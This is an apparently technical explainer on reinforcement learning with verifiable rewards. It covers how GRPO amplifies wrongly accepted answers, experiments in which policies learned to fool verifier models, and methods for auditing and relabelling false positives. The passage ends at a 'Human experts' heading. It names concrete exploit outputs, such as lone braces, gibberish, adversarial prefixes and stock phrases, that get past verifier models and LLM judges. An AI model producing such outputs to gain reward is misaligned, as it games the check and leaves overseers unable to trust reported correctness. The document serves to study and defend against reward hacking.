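# Retraining answer verifiers on false positives collected during reinforcement learning

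## Answer verifiers, false positives and the retraining loop

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a language model on problems whose answers a computer can check. After the model attempts a problem, a program or a second model compares its final answer with a known one, and the training algorithm makes the language model more likely to produce whatever passed. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of errors in such checks, trace the name to the Tülu 3 training recipe and the method's popularity to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Most open reasoning models now depend on the method.

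An answer verifier sometimes passes a wrong answer. Training then makes that kind of wrong answer more likely, and over a long run the model can settle on whichever kind passes most reliably. One remedy is to keep repairing the verifier during training. Engineers collect and label the wrong answers that passed, then use them to rewrite the verifier's rules or retrain the model that does the checking. It is unclear whether the repairs ever end or how many are needed, and there is little direct evidence from mathematics.

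The language model being trained is the *policy*, and a response sampled from it during training is a *rollout*. The *answer verifier* determines whether a rollout's answer matches the reference answer. It can be a *rule-based checker*, a program that extracts the final answer and compares it with the reference by string, numeric or symbolic rules. It can also be a *verifier model*, a language model (or a classifier built on one) that judges the rollout against the reference. A wrong answer that the verifier accepts is a *false positive*, and a correct answer that it rejects is a *false negative*.

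### From eight rollouts to one update

Most work in this area uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, or a close variant of it. For each prompt the policy samples a group of rollouts, commonly eight or sixteen. The verifier gives each a reward of 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it does not. GRPO then scores every rollout against its own group, using a quantity called the advantage:

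$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. A positive advantage raises the probability of every token in the rollout and a negative one lowers it, in proportion to the size of the advantage. The reward doesn't indicate which part of the text earned it, so the algorithm applies the same advantage to every token.

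When rewards are only 0 or 1, the advantages depend only on how many rollouts the verifier accepts. The formulas derived in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) imply that if the verifier accepts $k$ of $G$ rollouts, each accepted rollout gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ and each rejected one gets $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$.

Suppose a problem is too hard for the policy, and all eight of its attempts are wrong. Seven end in plausible but incorrect numbers, which the verifier rejects. The eighth ends in a single opening brace, which the verifier wrongly accepts. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the brace gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven attempts get −0.38 each. In a group split evenly between accepted and rejected answers, a correct answer gets +1. The false positive therefore receives more than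 two and a half times as much reinforcement per rollout as a correct answer to a problem of medium difficulty.

A perfect verifier would have given all eight rollouts a reward of 0. Every rollout would then sit exactly at the group mean, and the prompt would contribute nothing to the update. Bay and Yearick call such groups silent. The false positive therefore supplies all of the signal on this prompt, and the update points from the average ordinary failure towards the brace.

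Suppose the policy ends 1% of its rollouts on this prompt with a brace and never solves the problem. About 7.7% of its groups of eight will then contain at least one brace and reinforce it. The other 92% or so will provide no training signal, so nothing on that prompt will discourage the brace.

Some of this is specific to GRPO. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation inflates advantages on questions that the policy gets nearly all right or nearly all wrong. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division. The brace would then get an advantage of +0.875, compared with +0.5 for an accepted answer in an evenly split group, so the imbalance is smaller but remains. Another variant, DAPO, discards groups in which every attempt gets the same reward and samples more prompts to replace them. It would discard the groups in which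 every attempt was correctly rejected and keep the one with the brace, so if anything it should raise the weight of lone false positives in the batch.

### Random errors and systematic errors

Two rates describe how often a verifier errs. Write $r^*$ for the reward that a trusted check of correctness would give and $\tilde r$ for the reward the verifier actually gives. The false-positive rate is the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong answer, and the false-negative rate is the probability that it rejects a correct one:

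$$\rho^+ = P(\tilde r = 1 \mid r^* = 0), \qquad \rho^- = P(\tilde r = 0 \mid r^* = 1)$$

The *training reward* is the average of $\tilde r$ over many rollouts, and the *true reward* is the average of $r^*$. For someone repairing the verifier, the *exploit share*, the fraction of accepted rollouts whose answers are wrong, matters more than either. It depends on the policy's accuracy as well as on the verifier. If a verifier has a false-positive rate of 2% and a false-negative rate of 10%, about 1.5% of accepted rollouts are wrong on problems that the policy solves 60% of the time, and about 30% are wrong on problems that it solves 5% of the time. A verifier with a low false-positive rate can therefore still reinforce many wrong answers on the problems where the policy is weakest.

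The error rates don't show whether a verifier's errors are random or systematic, which determines whether they do lasting harm. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines an error as random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and as systematic if its probability also depends on the question or the response, for instance on a keyword or on how close the answer is to the right one.

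Random errors do less harm than the errors in the worked example above. A random false positive in a group of eight wrong rollouts still gets +2.65, but each of the eight was equally likely to be accepted, and the eight possible updates sum to exactly zero. Over many groups the updates cancel, because no feature of the text other than correctness predicts acceptance. A correct answer receives an average reward of $1-\rho^-$ and a wrong one receives $\rho^+$, so the policy still gains by being right as long as the difference, $J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$, is above zero. The noise mainly slows learning. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on the MATH-500 benchmark with the rewards flipped on 40% of the training questions, against 75.9% with clean rewards. In the same work, however, a Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30%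 of the rewards were flipped, where $J$ would be 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower progress.

A systematic error rewards the same kind of rollout every time, so its effects on the policy add up. If the verifier always accepts a closing brace, a rollout that ends in one earns 1 on every problem, while a correct answer earns $1-\rho^-$ on average. When the verifier also rejects some correct answers, ending in a brace earns a higher average reward than solving the problem, and it is far easier to do. An *exploit* is a feature like this, which gets wrong answers accepted and which the policy can learn to reproduce.

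The false-positive rate is then the share of the policy's wrong answers that carry the feature, and training raises it even though the verifier does not change. A low rate at the start of training therefore gives little assurance about how training will go. In controlled experiments with planted triggers, Egashira's group found that the initial rate did not determine whether training plateaued or collapsed.

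Gupta and Joshi add that a systematic error becomes an exploit only if the policy can produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. They mention a checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or larger. That error is deterministic, but a policy seems unlikely to learn to exploit it, because the policy does not choose the reference and getting within one of a large number generally requires nearly solving the problem. An error triggered by a brace at the end of the response is easier to exploit, because the policy controls whether to write the brace.

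### What happens when the verifier stays fixed

The clearest demonstration on mathematics is *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), in which Huang, Zeng and colleagues measured a range of verifiers on a fixed test set and then trained policies against several of them.

The test set contained 8,000 responses to problems from four mathematics datasets. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled each response as matching the reference or not, and on a sample of 1,000 examples (including some from general science) its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators. The researchers ran three widely used rule-based checkers on the responses of a strong reasoning model. At least 99% of the answers each checker accepted were correct, but on the hardest dataset the weakest checker accepted only 78% of the correct answers. It would reject, for example, an answer of 45° when the reference was π/4.

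To recover those answers, Huang and colleagues built a hybrid in which a rule-based checker runs first and a verifier model checks only the answers the rules reject. This raises recall, the share of correct answers accepted. It also means that a lone brace, which any sensible rule rejects, is passed to the verifier model, which might accept it.

They then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B base model with GRPO, using eight rollouts per prompt. At each checkpoint they sampled 1,000 training questions and used GPT-4o's grades of the policy's responses to approximate the true reward. The policy's best average over six mathematics benchmarks was 55.0 with the rule-based checker alone and 57.3 with the hybrid, which used an off-the-shelf 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model as the second checker.

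To improve the second check, the team fine-tuned the same small model on about 20,000 of its own verification transcripts, keeping those whose verdicts agreed with GPT-4o's. This made it a better verifier by the usual standard. On the answers that the rules had rejected, precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and recall from 0.49 to 0.62.

The verifier performed worse as a source of reward. Around iteration 450 the training reward surged, but GPT-4o's grades did not rise with it. Towards the end of the run those grades fell steeply and training collapsed. The best checkpoint before the collapse scored 55.6, barely above the rules alone. Most of the wrong answers the verifier accepted were either a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or a long stretch of gibberish. The same verifier also failed near step 400 on a second mathematics dataset and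 near step 200 on general science questions. In the science run, the policy finished slightly below the untrained model on the benchmark used for that run.

The team also attacked the verifiers directly, pairing 471 problems with wrong "answers" built from 13 patterns and counting how often each verifier accepted them. The table compares three of the verifier models.

| Verifier model giving the second opinion | Precision / recall on answers the rules rejected | Accepts empty symbols | Accepts gibberish | Accepts adversarial prefixes | During policy training |
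|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf reasoning model, 1.5B | 0.68 / 0.49 | 23.6% | 20.8% | 21.7% | Training reward stayed close to GPT-4o's grades |
| The same model, fine-tuned | 0.73 / 0.62 | 29.5% | 10.6% | 35.0% | Diverged near step 450 |
| xVerify-3B-Ia, fine-tuned | 0.90 / 0.78 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | Gap of at most 0.004 |

Fine-tuning halved the rate at which the small model accepted gibberish, but gibberish was still one of the two patterns the policy ended up producing. The off-the-shelf version accepted about a fifth of all gibberish and nearly a quarter of empty symbols, yet no policy exploited it. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was not strong enough to find those weaknesses. If so, the clean run reflects the limits of a 7-billion-parameter policy as much as the quality of the verifier, and a stronger policy might have broken it. Either way, neither test accuracy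 nor a set of prewritten attacks predicted which verifier would fail; the failure showed up in the policy's own rollouts.

The last row is evidence against the claim that a fixed verifier must fail. xVerify is discriminative, meaning that it outputs a verdict directly, while the other two write out a chain of reasoning first. The policy trained against it was still improving at step 550, with no sign of an exploit. The researchers therefore recommend discriminative verifiers, and one is probably worth trying before building a retraining loop, although this was a single run of moderate length. Fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the failures either, since xVerify is also fine-tuned, and general-verifier, a fine-tuned verifier that does write out its reasoning, gave better results than the rule-based checker on the second mathematics dataset.

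This kind of experiment also can't detect exploits that work on both models. If the policy had found one, the two reward curves would have risen together and the run would have looked healthy. GPT-4o has exploits of its own, and Gupta and Joshi report a study in which single symbols and generic reasoning openers got wrong answers past it 14.6% of the time on average.

### The loop

If the policy's rollouts reveal a verifier's weaknesses, the obvious next step is to retrain the verifier on them. A *round* is one pass through the following procedure.

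```
given:  policy P, verifier V, trusted check T
        replay set R = R_train + R_test, empty at the start

repeat:
    train      P for N steps on rewards from V
    sample     S = recent rollouts that V accepted
    audit      apply T to every rollout in S
    label      mark each rollout correct or false positive;
               add part of S to R_train and the rest to R_test
    update     V' = V with changed rules, or V retrained on R_train
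    test       measure V' on R_test
    swap in    if V' passes, V = V'; if not, go back to update
    resume     training P, from its current weights or an older checkpoint
```

The *audit* checks whether an accepted rollout is correct, using information the verifier lacks. It has to be more reliable than the verifier, and it is normally too slow or too expensive to run on every rollout, since otherwise it could serve as the reward itself. The *replay set* keeps labelled examples from earlier rounds, so that a verifier that learns to reject gibberish in round three does not start accepting braces again.

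Sampling only accepted rollouts is efficient because every false positive is among them. But the sample contains no false negatives, so a new verifier that is just stricter about everything can look like an improvement. Unless the test set also includes correct answers in awkward notation, taken from another source, the loop will gradually replace false positives with false negatives.

False positives are also hard to collect early. When exploits make up 1.5% of accepted rollouts, an audit of 200 should find about three false positives, which is not much to retrain on. After a collapse, nearly every accepted rollout is a false positive, but the policy has already been damaged.

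Under the advantage formula, a repaired verifier stops rewarding the brace, but it makes the brace less likely on a prompt only if it accepts at least one rollout in the group. In the earlier example of eight failed attempts, one of them ending in a brace, it rejects all eight, so every advantage is zero. If the group instead has one correct answer and seven braces, the correct answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and each brace gets −0.38, and the policy can recover. If the policy produces only braces, no rollout earns a reward and training makes no progress, however good the new verifier is. This is the reason for the choice of checkpoint in the last line.

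### Where the idea comes from

Retraining a reward model during reinforcement learning predates verifiable rewards. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on simulated robots and Atari games without giving them the game's score. People watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and the agent trained on the predictions. All three processes ran at the same time, so people kept judging clips of the agent's current behaviour. When the researchers gathered all the comparisons at the beginning and froze the reward model, the agents performed poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, and played volleys that repeated the same sequence endlessly. The frozen model had captured only part of the true reward, because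 its training data didn't include the behaviour that the agent later produced.

Language-model training adopted the idea in a slower, batched form. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a reward model fitted to the outputs of an early policy gives unreliable scores at the high end, where a trained policy operates, because it has mostly seen mediocre responses. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) responded by collecting new human comparisons on the outputs of their latest models. They mixed these with the old comparisons, which served as a replay set, and trained new reward models and then new policies on the mixture. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models to ones trained on the original data alone. Each iteration trained a new policy, whereas the loop above may continue training the existing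 policy. The experiments in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) also trained a new policy each time, but used a much larger reward model in place of human labellers.

According to *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), periodic retraining helps more when the interval is shorter, but shorter intervals also require training more models from scratch. In its experiments, the periodic method retrains every 400 batches and is compared with an algorithm that updates the reward model and the policy incrementally as new comparisons arrive.

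The other ancestor is adversarial training, in which a classifier trains on inputs that an opponent has built to make it fail. There is a slight historical link. Christiano and colleagues chose learning algorithms that could cope with a shifting reward, and cited as precedent Ho and Ermon's 2016 work on generative adversarial imitation learning, where an agent's reward comes from a classifier that is being trained to tell the agent from an expert. In the verifier loop, the policy finds the attacks while maximising its reward, so they take little extra work to collect, but they cover only the weaknesses that one policy happened to reach.

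## Finding and labelling wrongly accepted answers

The audit is the only step of the loop that adds information about which answers are correct. The engineer's other data (the rollouts, the verifier's verdicts and the reward curve) all come from the run itself. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that, in general, no analysis of these data can pick out the false positives.

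### What the training record leaves open

Moya and colleagues consider a run in which the verifier and the set of prompts stay fixed. They assume that the verifier has no false negatives, so $r^* \le \tilde r$ for every response, where $\tilde r$ is again the verifier's reward and $r^*$ the correct one. All rejected answers are therefore wrong, and only the accepted ones are in doubt. The training record $L_t$ contains every prompt, rollout and verdict up to time $t$, along with the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients. They make it this complete so that nobody can attribute the result to poor logging. The record lacks only evidence of correctness beyond the verdicts.

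Imagine the same run in two worlds. In one, every accepted answer is correct, so $r^* = \tilde r$. In the other, some accepted answers are wrong, and $r^*$ equals a different function $c_1$. Both runs start from the same weights and use the same random numbers, so the policy produces the same first rollout. The verifier gives it the same reward, since the verdict depends on the text and not on the truth, and the algorithm makes the same update. The same holds for every later step, so the two records never differ. Averaging over the random numbers gives Proposition 4.1:

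$$\mathrm{Law}(L_t \mid r^* = \tilde r) = \mathrm{Law}(L_t \mid r^* = c_1)$$

Here Law means the probability distribution of the record. An alarm computed from the record alone therefore goes off as often in the world without false positives as in the one with them.

Knowing that false positives exist does not help to locate them either. For any assignment $c_1$ under which the policy gives some correct answers and some false positives, the assignment $c_2 = \tilde r - c_1$ swaps the two groups, and both assignments fit the record. A monitor's verdict on any accepted rollout is wrong under one of them, so the monitor's chance of error is at least one half under $c_1$ or under $c_2$ (Proposition 4.2).

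Proposition 4.3 extends the argument from detection to control. Let $p_G$ be the probability that the policy gives a correct answer and $p_H$ the probability that it gives a false positive. An engineer would like to adjust the updates, using only the record, so that false positives become rarer and correct answers do not:

$$\dot p_H < 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \dot p_G \ge 0$$

The dots denote rates of change during training. Swapping the groups swaps $p_H$ and $p_G$, so under the other assignment the same update would have to lower $p_G$ without lowering $p_H$, and no update does both. This applies to the common defence of penalising the policy's KL divergence from a reference model, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the reference model's. If that divergence is $K$, the probability of a false positive can differ from the reference model's by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$,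 but the penalty does not influence whether it is higher or lower.

These limits apply to guarantees that must hold for every possible assignment of correctness. A method can still succeed on a particular task, and any reliable fact about what correct answers look like rules out some of the assignments. The limits still hold without the assumption about false negatives, because dropping it only adds assignments to the ones the proof uses. A verifier retrained on its own past verdicts, or on labels computed from reward curves and gradients, is therefore not guaranteed to improve, because those labels would have been the same whichever accepted answers were wrong.

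### How an unaudited run gets worse

Moya and colleagues also work out when false positives take over. For this they replace real training with gradient flow, in which the policy follows the exact gradient of the training reward in infinitely small steps. Write $p = p_G + p_H$ for the probability of acceptance, which is the training reward, and $q = p_H/p$ for the exploit share. The true reward is then $p_G = p(1-q)$, and it falls while the training reward rises whenever

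$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$$

The left side is the correctness lost as false positives make up more of the accepted answers, and the right side is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more answers overall. The exploit share can therefore grow for some time while the policy still improves.

Whether it grows depends on three gradients. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the gradients, with respect to the policy's parameters, of the log-probability of giving a correct answer, a false positive and a rejected answer. Proposition 3.2 states that the exploit share grows exactly when

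$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

The term containing $q$ is never negative. False positives contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to how common they are, so, with the gradients held fixed, this term increases their share faster as they become more common. The dot product can have either sign. It is positive when the changes that move the policy from rejected answers to correct ones also favour false positives over correct answers. If it is negative enough, the exploit share shrinks without any intervention.

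The simplest case of this feedback is a single prompt with three possible responses, one of each kind and each with its own adjustable score. The log-odds of the false positive against the correct answer then change at the rate $(1-p)(p_H - p_G)$, so whichever is already more common gains on the other. A real policy shares parameters between responses and may not behave this way. In small simulations with shared parameters, all starting with two-thirds of responses accepted, the true reward rose throughout when the exploit share began at 10%, rose and then fell when it began at 30%, and fell from the start when it began at 50%. With the starting share held at 30%, changing only the features of the rejected responses could make the decline start earlier or prevent it. This fits the finding by Egashira's group that the initial error rate does not determine the outcome.

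### Feeding audit labels straight to the policy

An audit breaks the symmetry between the two worlds because each label rules out every assignment that contradicts it. The loop described earlier uses the labels to retrain the verifier. Moya and colleagues instead use them to correct the policy's updates directly, without changing the verifier.

They estimate $h$, the gradient of $p_H$, from the false positives that the audit finds, and subtract a multiple of it from each training step. Correct answers and false positives share parameters, however, so pushing down on one kind can push down the other. To prevent that, they first remove from $h$ the part that lies along $g$, the gradient of the training reward:

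$$v = h - \frac{g\cdot h}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g$$

Subtracting $v$ leaves the probability of acceptance unchanged to first order, so if the verifier has no false negatives, any probability the correction removes from false positives must go to correct answers.

The audit can cover just a sample of rollouts. If each accepted rollout has a known chance $a$ of being audited, giving each detected false positive a weight of $1/a$ yields an unbiased estimate of $h$. The estimate is noisy when $a$ is small, and it does not cover rollouts that had no chance of being selected.

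There is also a bound on the exploit share over time. If the audits cover every false positive the policy produces, and the correction keeps a minimum effectiveness $\kappa$, then

$$q(t) - q_\infty \le \bigl(q(0) - q_\infty\bigr)\,e^{-\lambda\kappa t}, \qquad q_\infty = \frac{D}{4\lambda\kappa}$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the correction and $D$ bounds the pressure from the verifier's reward towards false positives. The influence of the initial exploit share fades, but the bound levels off at $q_\infty$, not zero. As long as the flawed verifier keeps rewarding the exploit, the correction has to keep working against it.

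The language-model experiment uses a custom task in which the policy, Qwen2-0.5B, replaces each of six digits with a pair of digits according to rules in the prompt. The verifier checks only the last pair of the twelve-digit result. Every prompt includes a hint with a correct last pair and at least one error in the other digits, so copying the hint earns the reward. The researchers first trained the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and rejected answers, then ran GRPO on 20 batches of 16 rollouts. The table gives averages over five runs on test prompts.

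| Training | Accepted | Correct | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| GRPO with correction, every accepted rollout audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| GRPO with correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| The same, without removing the part along $g$ | 99.5% | 96.1% | 3.4% |

Auditing a quarter of the accepted rollouts took an average of 72 labels per run, compared with 293 for auditing all of them. Removing the component along $g$ didn't change the final result, but the policy reached it sooner. After five batches with full auditing, the model's accuracy on a separate set of prompts was 85.0%, compared with 65.6% under the plain correction.

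So few labels (72) were enough largely because of the set-up. The researchers had taught the model the exploit beforehand, so more than half of the accepted answers were wrong at the start and almost any sample contained many examples. With an exploit share of 1.5%, 72 audits would find about one example. The experiment still shows that a modest number of accurate labels can prevent a collapse that GRPO alone would cause, at least when the audits start with the first batch and there is one main exploit to find.

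### Why warning signs still help

Engineers do catch exploits by watching the reward curve, which seems to contradict Proposition 4.1. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports a typical case, in which Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was trained against a fixed verifier model. Around step 120, the training reward jumped to nearly 1 while accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark dropped from 58% to below 52%. Stopping the run when the reward jumped would have been the right decision.

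The same curve would have appeared if the policy had suddenly learned to solve nearly every training problem. Engineers dismiss that explanation because they assume, from knowledge that is not in the record, that small models do not master a difficult problem set in a few dozen steps. The MATH-500 score is more clearly outside information because it comes from a separate test.

A warning sign is therefore reliable only if the assumption behind it holds. A jump in reward can occur without any false positives. For example, Gupta and Joshi mention policies that learn to put their final answers in a LaTeX box because a widely used rule-based checker checks for one, and this habit raises their reward. An exploit that spreads slowly, however, produces no jump. In the same survey, they describe a logic task, outside mathematics, on which the training reward and the true reward diverged from about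 step 250 even though the checker was a deterministic program.

### Choosing which rollouts to audit

The simplest plan is to audit accepted rollouts drawn uniformly at random. It requires no assumptions about what the exploit looks like, and it is the only plan discussed here that estimates the exploit share without reweighting. If an audit of 200 rollouts finds no false positives, the exploit share is below about 1.5% with 95% confidence. However, a sample of 200 can easily miss rare exploits, since one that appears in 1 in 1,000 accepted rollouts has only an 18% chance of turning up.

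Spreading the sample over many prompts makes it go further. Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement of a rule-based checker's errors in groups of eight rollouts, which found a correlation of 0.53 between errors in the same group, although shared difficulty of the prompt may explain part of it. For $n$ observations with equal correlation $c$ between each pair, the usual formula for the equivalent number of independent ones is

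$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)c}$$

With $n = 8$ and $c = 0.53$, this comes to 1.7. If a verifier's false positives cluster to a similar degree, auditing all eight rollouts of one prompt gives slightly less information than auditing two rollouts from different prompts.

Uniform sampling also spends most of the audit on easy problems, where accepted answers are less likely to be wrong. Suppose the earlier verifier, with a false-positive rate of 2% and a false-negative rate of 10%, grades a policy that solves half the prompts 60% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. The harder half produces only about 10% of accepted rollouts but about 70% of the false positives. An audit of only those rollouts would find that 30% were false positives, compared with 4% in a uniform sample. These false positives also affect the policy most, because GRPO gives larger advantages to accepted rollouts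 when few in the group pass.

Engineers can look for wrongly accepted answers by tracking how often the verifier accepts the policy's answers to each problem and auditing the problems where that rate jumps from near zero. As with the overall reward curve, the assumption is that a sudden jump suggests an exploit, and real jumps are less likely on hard problems. This method misses exploits that were present from the start, exploits that grow slowly, and exploits on problems the policy could already solve, where the acceptance rate has little room to rise. A run normally visits each problem once per pass through the data, with eight or sixteen rollouts each time, so a jump can be sampling noise or can be several hundred steps old by the time it shows.

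Looking for repeated text is an easier way to find false positives, because policies that find an exploit often settle on one form of words. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, 94% of a policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". In another study, five of ten runs on a mathematics dataset collapsed, and 88% of the false positives were empty outputs. An engineer can group accepted rollouts by their final lines and audit a few from each large group. An even simpler test for final answers needs no labeller. If the verifier has accepted the same string against reference answers of 7, π/4 and 120, at least two of those verdicts are wrong, because one expression cannot equal three different numbers. That fact about correctness again comes from outside the record.

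Repetition alone is weak evidence of an exploit, since correct solutions also share stock phrases. Many exploits produce varied text, too. The gibberish in the experiments by Huang's group would probably be hard to group by exact wording. In the digit-replacement task above, each prompt had its own random hint, so the copied answers varied and had the same format as correct ones. Grouping by text would have missed this exploit, which made up 97% of the policy's output.

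The remaining option is to run a second verifier over the accepted rollouts and audit the ones it rejects. This can find exploits that are rare, varied and spread over problems of every difficulty, unless the second verifier accepts them too. According to Gupta and Joshi, one study of model-based verifiers found that most of the responses the verifiers disagreed on were incorrect, which is encouraging. The rejected rollouts look very different when the second verifier is a rule-based checker, as the next part shows.

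Each targeted method misses some wrongly accepted answers, so it is probably sensible to combine these methods with a uniform sample. The $1/a$ weights from the audit correction still make it possible to estimate the exploit share, as long as every accepted rollout has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Checking only disagreements gives shared exploits zero chance of selection, so reweighting cannot account for them.

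### Labelling with a rule-based checker

A person or an automated checker then has to judge whether each sampled rollout is correct. A rule-based checker takes very little compute and is hard to fool with a brace or a stock phrase, so it seems a natural source of labels for retraining a verifier model. Hong and colleagues tested Math-Verify, an open-source checker that parses mathematical expressions and compares them symbolically, on 1,098 responses from the mathematics part of VerifyBench, a benchmark of labelled responses. They also tested Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose language model, on the same responses.

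| | Math-Verify accepts | Math-Verify rejects | Qwen3-4B accepts | Qwen3-4B rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (549) | 345 | 204 | 543 | 6 |
| Wrong answers (549) | 15 | 534 | 58 | 491 |

When Math-Verify accepts an answer, the answer is correct 96% of the time. But it accepts only 63% of correct answers, because it rejects many whose format it cannot parse. A search for false positives depends on its rejections, which are poor evidence that an answer is wrong.

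Suppose that a verifier model has accepted 1,000 rollouts, of which 100 are wrong, and that Math-Verify's errors are independent of the model's. Math-Verify rejects 534/549 of the wrong answers, or about 97, and 204/549 of the 900 correct ones, or about 334. Of the 431 rollouts that the model accepted and Math-Verify rejected, only 22.5% are therefore wrong. If an engineer labelled all 431 as false positives and retrained the model on them, more than three quarters of the labels would teach it to reject a correct answer. Most of those answers would be correct ones in unusual notation, which are the reason for using a verifier model.

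The independence assumption has only a modest effect here. If Qwen3-4B is the verifier in use, the counts in the table limit how much its errors can overlap with Math-Verify's. With 10% of accepted answers wrong, the figure stays between 18% and 23% across the overlaps those counts allow.

Math-Verify's recall on VerifyBench is low compared with other studies. Gupta and Joshi report average recall of 86% to 93% for rule-based checkers on mathematics. They also report one measurement on MATH-500 in which the checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. The next table repeats the calculation for those values, still assuming that the checker rejects 97.3% of wrong answers. Each entry is the share of the pile that is actually wrong.

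| Correct answers the checker accepts | 1.5% of accepted rollouts wrong | 10% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62.8% (Math-Verify on VerifyBench) | 3.8% | 22.5% | 52.9% |
| 86% | 9.6% | 43.6% | 74.9% |
| 89.6% (MATH-500) | 12.5% | 51.0% | 80.0% |
| 93% | 17.5% | 60.7% | 85.6% |

Higher recall helps, but even at 93% nearly two-fifths of the labels are wrong when the exploit share is 10%. Early in a run, when catching an exploit would do the most good, the exploit share is around 1.5% and at least four out of five labels are wrong in every row of the table. Measured error rates are also high. In an audit cited by Gupta and Joshi, 38.5% of 226,000 responses that a rule-based checker had rejected were correct. The share would presumably be higher among rejected responses that a competent verifier model had accepted.

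An engineer should also measure the checker's recall in the exact configuration being used, because the same software can give very different results when configured differently. The survey describes four configurations of common checkers that accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of reference answers rewritten in equivalent forms. Two configurations of one library gave different verdicts on half of the rewritten answers.

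In a hybrid verifier like the one Huang's group built, the rule-based checker can't show which answers the model wrongly accepted, because it has already rejected every answer passed to the model. Rule-based labels are more reliable when they mark an answer correct, and *Cooper* uses Math-Verify only to label its correct examples.

### Stronger models and panels of models

On the same 1,000 rollouts, Qwen3-4B would be a far better labeller than Math-Verify. It would reject about 89 of the 100 wrong answers and only 10 of the 900 correct ones, so 90% of its rejections would be right. The labels would be more precise still if the engineer treated every answer that Math-Verify accepts as correct and sent only the other 431 to Qwen3-4B. It would reject about 91 of those, including 87 wrong answers. Label precision would be 96%, compared with 22.5% for Math-Verify alone, but 13 of the 100 false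 positives would remain marked as correct.

These figures assume that the labeller's errors are independent of those of the verifier in use, which is much less plausible when both are language models. If both accept answers that use the same exploit, the labeller marks these false positives as correct and the retrained verifier learns to accept them with more confidence. Using a larger model does little to prevent this. In the study of single symbols and reasoning openers mentioned earlier, Gupta and Joshi report average false-positive rates of 81% for Llama-3-70B and 67% for Qwen2.5-72B, against 6% for OpenAI's o1. Other models reject too many correct answers. The reward model AceMath-7B-RM wrongly accepted only 2% of answers on one test but rejected 39% of the correct ones.

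Giving the labeller the reference answer probably makes the labels much more accurate. The survey cites a verifier without access to references that rejected 49% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest. As the model producing the responses became stronger, the verifier went from rejecting 68% of wrong responses to rejecting 17%. An audit that concentrates on hard problems, as the arithmetic above supports, would send a labeller without references the cases it handles worst.

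Requiring two labellers to agree gives cleaner labels. To train their verifier model, Hong and colleagues collected 65,000 responses from 11 language models, labelled each with both Math-Verify and Qwen3-4B, and kept the 58,700 on which the two agreed. However, this filter tends to remove correct answers in awkward notation, which Math-Verify rejects and Qwen3-4B accepts, and wrong answers that fool only Qwen3-4B. The verifier trained on the remaining labels scored 89% on VerifyBench, higher than every other verifier in their comparison, but it was still not safe to train against, because the policy exploited it around step 120.

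The same filter would not work if one of the two labellers were the verifier in use. That verifier accepts every false positive by definition, so whenever the other labeller correctly rejects one, the two disagree and the filter discards the example. The only false positives left would be those that both labellers accepted, and these would be wrongly labelled "correct".

Adding models to a panel provides less independent information than their number suggests. Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), as Gupta and Joshi summarise it, found that a panel of nine frontier models carries about as much information as two independent judges. Under the formula given earlier, this implies an average correlation of 0.44. If each judge accepted 10.6% of wrong answers, as Qwen3-4B does in the table, nine independent judges would all accept the same wrong answer about once in 600 million cases,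 while two would do so about once in 90. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one. A different aggregation method did better in another study and neutralised two known exploit phrases, but nobody has yet tested either approach during reinforcement learning.

An average correlation over ordinary responses may also understate how often the judges make the same mistakes in an audit. The audited rollouts come from a policy that training has pushed toward text that a language model will wrongly accept, and the judges are language models. If a panel is the only option, including a rule-based checker will probably help more than adding a tenth model, because the checker's errors have a different cause.

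### Human experts

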